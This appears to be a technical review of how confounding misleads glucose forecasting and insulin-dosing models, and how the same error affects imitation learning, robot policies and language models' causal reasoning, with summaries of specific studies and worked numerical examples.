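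Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning*, impose a strict rule. Their model predicts each change in glucose as the sum of a straight line and a flexible curve. The effect of one more unit of insulin is therefore

slope of the line + slope of the curve

The researchers calculate a limit on how steeply the curve can rise with insulin, and require the line to fall faster than that. The sum of the two slopes is then negative at every dose. The same method ensures that carbohydrate raises predicted glucose.

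They tested the model on hospital records from 40 people with type 1 diabetes and 55 with type 2, starting after two days of data per person. Nearly 100% of its predictions had the right direction, compared with 67.8% for type 1 and 59.4% for type 2 without the constraints. The constraints also made forecasts more accurate. In type 2 diabetes, the average error after meals fell from 41.3 to 34.2 mg/dL. Ruling out impossible effects gives the model fewer ways to fit noise, which helps when there is so little data.

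Other methods from 2025 and 2026 also target the response to a dose. *Interventional Flow Matching* (2026), by Amirreza Dolatpour Fathkouhi, Justin Lee and Heman Shakeri, adds a training penalty that controls how a generative forecaster responds to its inputs. Interchange intervention training, which Esponera and Cinà applied to glucose, instead pushes a network's internal steps towards a simulator's.

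### The right sign with the wrong size

A sign constraint can leave a model with an estimated treatment effect near zero, even when the drug works. In the example of the hidden need, the best slope for prediction was +0.6, which made the drug look harmful. If a constraint allows only slopes of zero or below, the error is smallest at zero, so training will stop there and the model will predict that the drug has no effect.

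This matters for dosing because a popular type of controller uses a forecaster to predict the effects of candidate doses (Lee, Pop-Busui and colleagues, 2024, *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting*). As the earlier example of correction doses showed, such a controller withholds insulin if its model has reversed the effect, but may recommend far too much if the model has the right direction and underestimates the size. Correcting only the sign could therefore turn a missed dose into an overdose.

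Zou and colleagues limit this risk by having their model rank options that an expert has already judged safe. Cai and colleagues limit the dose directly. Their program subtracts insulin still active in the body, penalizes low glucose more heavily than high glucose, and penalizes departures from the previous day's dose.

With these safeguards, Cai and colleagues' program kept ten virtual adults in the UVA/Padova simulator within the target range for a median of 90.1% of the time, compared with 85.9% for a standard dose calculator. With the program, they spent practically no time below the range. This result is more informative than the sign test because choosing a good dose requires a reasonable estimate of the effect's size, which the constraints did not supply. But the simulation did not include the program without constraints, and the safeguards may account for part of the result.

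The comparison with doctors' doses is weaker evidence. For people with type 1 diabetes, 65% of the recommended mealtime doses were within 20% of what the doctors gave, but the penalty already keeps each recommendation close to the previous dose for that meal, which the doctors had also chosen. In several examples, the version without constraints changed the dose in the wrong direction, but no patient followed either version's recommendations.

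### Does the improvement extend to other questions?

A model trained to pick 100 grams of carbohydrate over 50 will do well when tested on that same choice. Zou and colleagues' main test used new sessions but the same four sets of interventions. It shows that the models can apply the supplied rankings to people and situations outside the training data, but not that they learned anything about treatments missing from those rankings.

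In an additional experiment, the researchers trained the models only on sets that changed either carbohydrate or insulin, never both. They then tested the models on sessions with 45 grams of carbohydrate and 2.25, 3 or 4.5 units of insulin. These doses correspond to one unit per 20, 15 and 10 grams, ratios that clinicians often have to choose between. For moderate values of α, most models made fewer errors than when trained for prediction alone.

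The carbohydrate is the same in all three options, so a model can answer correctly using only the rule that less insulin means higher glucose, which it had already learned from the insulin sets. The result shows that the model still applies this rule when a meal accompanies the dose. A harder test would vary both inputs, for example by comparing 30 grams of carbohydrate and 1 unit of insulin with 60 grams and 4 units, where the answer depends on the sizes of the effects.

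Supplied knowledge can in principle answer other questions by combining with the data. In the earlier example of a fixed dosing ratio, the records show only that

b₁ + 1.5 b₂ = −0.5

where b₁ is the effect of carbohydrate and b₂ that of insulin. Suppose that a researcher supplies only the fact that carbohydrate raises glucose, so b₁ is positive. Then b₂ must be below −1/3, and the model has to conclude that insulin lowers glucose. The reverse does not work. If the researcher supplies only the sign of insulin, b₂ could be −0.2, and b₁ would also be −0.2, so carbohydrate would appear to lower glucose.

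Even specifying both signs does not determine the sizes of the effects. The true pair (1, −1) and the pair (10, −7) both fit the records, and the causal loss is lower for the second pair because its effects are larger.

A better experiment would therefore be to supply the carbohydrate rankings, withhold everything about insulin, and test the model on insulin. The T1DEXI study randomly assigned participants to aerobic, resistance or interval exercise, so researchers could also leave the exercise rankings out of training and compare the model's predicted differences with those between the randomized groups. Zou and colleagues instead used an assumed ranking of heart rates, so their published results don't include this check.

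Cai and colleagues' constraints improved forecasts after meals, which is some evidence that constraints do more than correct the signs. But these are still forecasts under usual care. Jenna Wiens and colleagues at the University of Michigan found that forecasters with lower error do not necessarily keep glucose in range for longer when combined with a standard controller.

The evidence so far supports using these methods for treatments whose direction of effect is well known, where they prevent obvious mistakes with little downside. It gives much less reason to trust the same model about a drug whose effect it wasn't given. Confounding may differ for every drug, so correcting a model's error about insulin may not correct its error about norepinephrine. Extra training can also make a model worse. For example, preference optimization reversed all three of FlatASCEND's correct comparisons between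 diabetes drugs.

### Randomized variation in doses

When a treatment's effect is unknown, the records need more information. The most direct way to get it is to vary each dose slightly at random, within the range that a clinician considers equally acceptable.

The earlier feedback loop shows how such a change could help. There, a unit of insulin lowered glucose by 30 mg/dL, the dosing rule gave 0.02 units per mg/dL, and the slope of glucose on insulin was +34. The doses also varied for reasons outside the loop, with a standard deviation of half a unit. Suppose this variation is a random number r that the pump draws and records.

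When r is one unit higher, the total dose rises by only 0.625 units, because glucose falls and the rule then gives less. Glucose is 18.75 mg/dL lower. Dividing one change by the other gives the true effect:

−18.75 / 0.625 = −30 mg/dL per unit

Meals and other influences on glucose cancel out because they are unrelated to r. Statisticians call r an *instrument*. The same records give +34 or −30, depending on whether the analysis uses the random part of the dose. If the records also include the glucose reading that prompted each dose, a model that forecasts one step at a time can use the random variation without being given r.

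The drawback is the number of doses required. If other influences move glucose by 50 mg/dL, as before, about 256 doses give a standard error of 10 mg/dL. Making the random changes a fifth as large is safer, but the same precision then takes 25 times as many doses, or 6,400. A manufacturer could collect that many in 16 days from 100 people who each take four doses a day.

Simulations support the principle. EHRFlow came close to the true effect of blood pressure drugs when the researchers decided who was treated. Rubin-Falcone and colleagues delayed three quarters of the simulated insulin doses to a random time between 20 minutes and two hours after the meal, because otherwise the effects of insulin and food would have been hard to separate. These delays may be why their restriction on signs made so little difference in the simulation. Namazi and Shakeri have released their simulated runs with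 altered insulin plans, but they trained their own models only on the ordinary runs.

Existing rules sometimes provide similar variation without an experiment. Suppose a protocol gives insulin whenever glucose exceeds 180 mg/dL. People at 179 and 181 are nearly alike, but only the person at 181 gets the dose. *Non-parametric Causal Inference in Dynamic Thresholding Designs* (2025) develops this comparison for rules that are applied repeatedly and tests it in the UVA/Padova simulator. Raising the threshold slightly had almost no effect on the next reading but raised glucose over the long run. A standard method, which misses the later effects, produced confidence intervals that never contained the true long-run effect. This design estimates the effect of a small change in the threshold, not the effect of insulin at every glucose level.

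### Trial results and reasons for treatment

Researchers could also train the model on trial results, using a loss that penalizes the squared gap between the model's average predicted effect and the trial's, with less weight on imprecise trials. Unlike a loss that rewards the right ranking, this would supply the size of the effect as well as its sign. In the fixed-ratio example, a trial showing that b₂ = −1 would also determine that b₁ = 1 and rule out the exaggerated pair (10, −7).

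The hybrid loss used only rankings, so Zou and colleagues' results don't show how well this would work. Matching an average would not ensure that the model is right about each type of patient. A trial used in training could also no longer serve as an independent test, so researchers would have to set some trials aside for testing, preferably of different drugs.

Finally, hospitals and device makers can record more about why someone chose a treatment. A dose calculator could record the meal a person is about to eat, the dose it recommended and the person's reason for changing that dose. In the zidovudine study, adjusting for the measurements doctors had used to guide treatment reversed the estimated effect. Neural versions of g-computation can use such information but can't replace it if it's missing.

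Reasons are harder to record on a hospital ward than in a pump. A nurse who has to explain every dose may choose the first item on a menu. An entry such as "looked unwell" measures need only roughly, and the earlier severity score example showed that a rough measure may not be enough to correct the sign.

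## Do language models and agents trained on recorded behavior make the same error?

The forecasting models in the earlier sections predict what follows a treatment that someone else chose. Other models choose actions themselves, by predicting what an expert would do next and then doing it. Engineers use this method, *imitation learning*, to train robots and self-driving cars. A language model learns similarly, by predicting the next word of text that people wrote. These models can make much the same error as a forecaster that treats a large insulin dose as a sign of high glucose, except that they make the false inference from their own actions.

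### Treating one's own action as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the error with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records don't include the prize's location before each choice.

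When the expert chooses, the model forecasts perfectly. It gives each box a 50% chance of being the expert's choice, and once the expert has opened one, it correctly predicts a prize. If the model picks box 1 itself, at random, it still predicts a prize with certainty, because every opened box in the records contained one. That prediction uses P(prize | box 1), which is 1, but the chance of a prize when the model picks is P(prize | do(box 1)), which is only 1/2. The prize's location is a hidden common cause of the expert's action and the outcome, like the hidden need for a drug in the earlier example, so the expert's choice gives information about the location, which a random choice does not.

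The error can grow over repeated attempts. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, a machine has five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time, and each of the others pays out 25% of the time. The expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

Suppose a model trained on the expert's records pulls lever 3 at random and wins nothing. Before the pull, each lever had a 20% chance of being the best. If the model treats its own pull as an observation, it weights each lever by its starting probability, the chance that the expert would have pulled lever 3 if that lever were the best, and the chance that the pull would then have won nothing.

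lever 3: 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03

each other lever: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015

If it treats the pull as an intervention, the middle factor drops out, because no expert chose the lever.

| | Pull treated as an observation | Pull treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of lever 3 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Weight of each other lever | 0.015 | 0.15 |
| Probability that lever 3 is best | 33% | 8% |
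| Chance of pulling lever 3 next | 27% | 14% |

In the first column, losing has raised the probability that lever 3 is the best. The pull counts as 6 to 1 evidence for the lever and the loss as only 3 to 1 evidence against it, so each losing pull doubles the odds that it is the best. After ten losses in a row, the model would assign a 99.6% probability to lever 3 being the best.

Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 pulls with each method. Two of the three runs that treated pulls as observations settled on a wrong lever, while all three that treated them as interventions found the best one. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) tested the same problem with 100 runs of 2,000 pulls for each setting. In the settings where imitation failed, the model kept repeating its first choice and was right only about one time in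 five.

Imitation worked in more settings when the expert made more mistakes. More competent experts leave more misleading records, as careful clinicians do, because their choices are stronger evidence of what they know. If the expert pulled the best lever only 30% of the time and each other lever 17.5%, a pull would favor that lever being the best by just 1.7 to 1, and a losing pull of lever 3 would lower its probability of being the best from 20% to 12.5%.

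One remedy is to let the model act during training and have the expert say what they would have done in the same situation. A fixed set of records does not allow this, because if the model's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of that record no longer applies. Another record that starts with the model's action may come from a case with a different hidden fact. Ortega and colleagues therefore say that more records of the same kind do not solve the problem, though they add that the problem matters little when later observations quickly reveal the hidden fact.

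### Language models and their own mistakes

Writers often know things they don't write down. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that is unsure who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In its training text, people who named an author usually knew who it was, so the model may treat its own guess as evidence that Maxwell is the author and repeat the mistake in later sentences.

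Douglas and colleagues tested the mechanism on a small transformer that had to open a lock with 15 switches. The first ten digits of the code were always the same and the last five varied, but the experts in the training data knew the whole code. The model had no way to determine the last five digits, yet it predicted success after setting those switches, as if an expert had set them. They then trained it further on its own attempts, labeled with their real results. This reduced the gap between its predictions and the truth from 1.39 to 0.18 on their measure. The model opened the lock about as often as before (17% against 16%), because the extra training could not teach it digits that kept changing.

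Companies also train chat models on the models' own outputs, for example with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Douglas and colleagues argue that this training can reduce the error, so the error should be most severe in models that have only learned to predict recorded text.

An action can also be misleading evidence about the skill of whoever took it. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which players choose a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time, and a diamond followed by any heart loses. Among players who choose at random, only a third of the winners start with a diamond, because most players who start with one choose a heart later. A model that imitates the winners will therefore start with a heart two thirds of the time, although after a diamond it would have played the other two diamonds and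 won.

Full-sized language models tend to build on mistakes in the text they are given. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put failed attempts at a problem into the input of 11 models. Performance on eight reasoning tasks fell by 10–20%, and the new answers contained errors similar in structure to those in the failed attempts. Outside feedback did not eliminate the effect. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, and that larger models are still susceptible when they don't use step-by-step reasoning.

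Models can also recover from errors in their reasoning. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted such errors and found that every model tested had some ability to correct them. R1, which its developer had trained to reason at length, corrected them far better than the others.

These experiments do not show that Ortega and colleagues' mechanism is responsible. A model might repeat an error because text often repeats itself, or because an error suggests a careless author who will make more. A more direct test would give a model the same false statement twice, labeled once as an expert's knowledge and once as the model's own random guess. A model that handled its own actions correctly would not treat the guess as evidence.

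### The brake light

Imitation can also fail when nothing is hidden. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, a driver who is already braking usually continues, so the light strongly predicts braking. The network learns to brake when the light is on, and on the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light is still off. A network that receives images without the dashboard has to rely on the view of the road, and it drives better.

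Ordinary accuracy hides the problem. Suppose a driver starts or stops braking once every 50 video frames. A network that always repeats the previous action would be right in 98% of frames but wrong every time the driver starts or stops braking.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in the video game Pong by displaying the player's previous move on the screen. The network then predicted the expert's moves more accurately but played worse. In an earlier simulated driving experiment they cite, giving a network the car's recent path improved its predictions, but the car covered only about half the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions.

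They called this a causal problem, since the network mistakes an effect of braking for its cause. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, disagree because the previous action is in the data and so is not a hidden confounder. They argue that with unlimited data covering every situation, a flexible enough network would learn when to brake. They attribute the failure to the network's mistakes, which affect its next input and lead it into situations that are rare in the expert's records. They agree that a hidden cause would make imitation fail even with unlimited data. Better coverage can therefore help in the brake light example but not in the example with the boxes.

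Later work has also found the opposite fault. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, confirmed that an older type of robot controller copies its past actions too closely, but found that newer controllers based on diffusion models, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, rely on them too little. Training the newer controllers to reconstruct past actions as well as predict new ones tripled their average success rate. But *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) still found causal confusion in robot models that take images and written instructions. When told to pack a burger and then fries, the models went straight to the fries.

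### Interventions in training, observations in the question

Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, tested whether examples of interventions can teach a model the right sign. The main experiments used small transformers (about 26 million parameters) trained on numerical records of simulated systems instead of ordinary text.

In each test system, a hidden variable raises X and lowers Y. X and Y are therefore negatively correlated, even though raising X raises Y. In one system, the correlation in the observational records was −0.86, but setting X from outside showed a positive effect of about 0.53. This is a case of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a relationship changes sign once the analysis accounts for another variable, such as meals in the insulin diary.

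Each question gave the model a few records from a system and asked what Y would be if someone set X to a certain value. Xun trained separate models on questions with different kinds of records. In all three cases in the table, the correct answers used in training came from interventions.

| Records in the question | Right sign | Almost no effect | Reversed sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational only | 7 of 50 | 14 | 29 |
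| Observational and interventional | 18 of 50 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventional only | 41 of 50 | 5 | 4 |

The records are noisy, so even an ideal method would get the sign wrong in about 9% of systems. The four reversals in the last row are no more than one would expect from that noise.

In another set of runs, Xun kept the records in the questions observational and raised the share of training examples with interventional answers from 0% to 100%. The number of correct signs did not increase. The average predicted slope grew from 0.17 to 0.38 in size but still had the wrong sign.

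The extra examples did not help because each system is different, and the model has to identify the system from the records in the question. If those records are purely observational, their correlation is the main clue to the direction of the effect. Xun notes that this clue is right for most pairs of variables, since only a few pairs have the hidden common cause. Training therefore rewards the model for copying the sign of the correlation, even if every answer comes from an intervention. The model can learn from the answers how large effects tend to be, but it can't learn from them what a new system's records leave out.

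The model that learned from mixed records had learned to use interventional records, but Xun found that observational records in the same question interfered with this. Doubling the number of interventional records in the question did not help. Removing the observational records, without retraining the model, changed the average predicted effect from −9% to +56% of its true size, and the sign was right in 7 of 9 systems.

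A further test varied the amount of observational data. With four interventional records and one observational record, the model got the sign right in 31 of 37 systems. With four of each, it got the sign right in 17 and reversed it in 11. Replacing the observational numbers with zeros removed most of the interference, so the numbers themselves, and not just the length of the question, caused it.

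The 41 correct answers overstate how well the model could infer an effect's sign from the evidence. All the true effects in the test were positive, so a model that always predicted a positive effect would have scored 50 out of 50. On a separate set of systems with both positive and negative effects, the model trained only on interventional records gave the wrong sign for 24 of the 27 negative effects. Xun then retrained it on systems with randomly chosen signs. The retrained model could infer the sign in new systems of the same kind, with predicted effects averaging 74% of their true size, but it still favored positive answers on the separate set.

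Xun also trained larger models, with 0.93 billion parameters. The one trained on mixed records reversed the sign of the effect in 14 of the 44 systems for which it gave usable answers, while the one trained only on interventional records did so in 3 of 50. But that second model got the sign right in only 14 systems and predicted almost no effect in the other 33, so the experiment gives little indication of what a full-sized language model would do. If the interference also occurs in full-sized models, adding raw patient records to a prompt that already contains trial results could make the answer worse.

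### Causal facts that people have written down

Hospital records show what clinicians did and what happened next. Books and articles also explain what treatments do, often based on experiments. A language model can answer that insulin lowers glucose because many texts state this, without having to infer it from dosing records.

*Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (Weisenthal, 2025) illustrates this difference with statins. A model that imitates clinicians who prescribe statins for high cholesterol will reproduce their decisions, whether or not the drugs prevent heart attacks. Trial results and knowledge of how statins block an enzyme provide information about the effect itself. Imitation can pass on the benefit of this information if the clinicians used it, but it can't correct the medical community's mistakes. Weisenthal therefore cautions against training a model to imitate medical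 notes.

Text may also teach a model how to discover causes. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) shows that agents trained only on recorded behavior can learn strategies for experimenting, especially when the records include explanations in words. They can then use those strategies once they can act. According to the paper, confounding is still a problem for such learners, and training through action should generally work better.

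A model can answer a causal question correctly by recalling a fact or by inferring it from data, and the answer alone does not show which it did. Yu and Zhou (2026) try to separate the two in *Caliper* by hiding the names of the variables. Their questions give the causal structure and the relevant probabilities, so a reader can calculate the answer. "Smoking" becomes X₁ and "cancer" becomes X₂, but the calculation stays the same.

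The table gives the average accuracy of five models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters. The questions are yes-or-no, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Type of question | Real names | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| All interventional | 61.8% | 54.2% |
| Treatment effects only | 72.0% | 61.3% |

The largest drops were in subjects whose answers the models could have learned from text, such as vaccines (21 percentage points) and smoking (12 points). Nine larger models, with up to 671 billion parameters, lost an average of 6.7 points on the interventional questions. Much of the models' apparent skill therefore seems to come from familiar names.

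Accuracy on the observational questions did not fall with placeholders, so Yu and Zhou argue that placeholders do not simply make every question harder. But that accuracy was already at the level of guessing and could hardly fall further. The main test also required an immediate answer, so the models could not work through a calculation first. Prompts that asked for structured reasoning did not restore the lost accuracy, but the results provide little evidence about newer models that reason at length before answering.

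Recall helps when a fact is well established, and it probably helped the frontier language model in the earlier test on clinical trials. It is less dependable for obscure facts. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found that models did no better on causal statements that had appeared in their training text than on ones that had not. According to the paper, one appearance may not be enough, since reliable memorization can take a hundred or more repetitions.

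A frequently repeated causal claim can also be wrong, because much of the medical literature is based on observational data. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested whether 22 open models could state the strength of evidence for medical claims, including 395 once-standard practices that randomized trials had later overturned. The models' stated grades were no better than chance. A simple statistical model could partly recover the strength of the evidence from their internal activations, but it relied mostly on wording. Users therefore can't rely on these language models to distinguish a drug effect shown in several trials from one that rests on a confounded comparison.

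A new drug may have no published effect for a language model to recall. The model could still help, because its training text also describes methods such as g-computation, and it might apply them to patient records instead of copying the raw association. The result would depend on the assumption of no unmeasured confounding.
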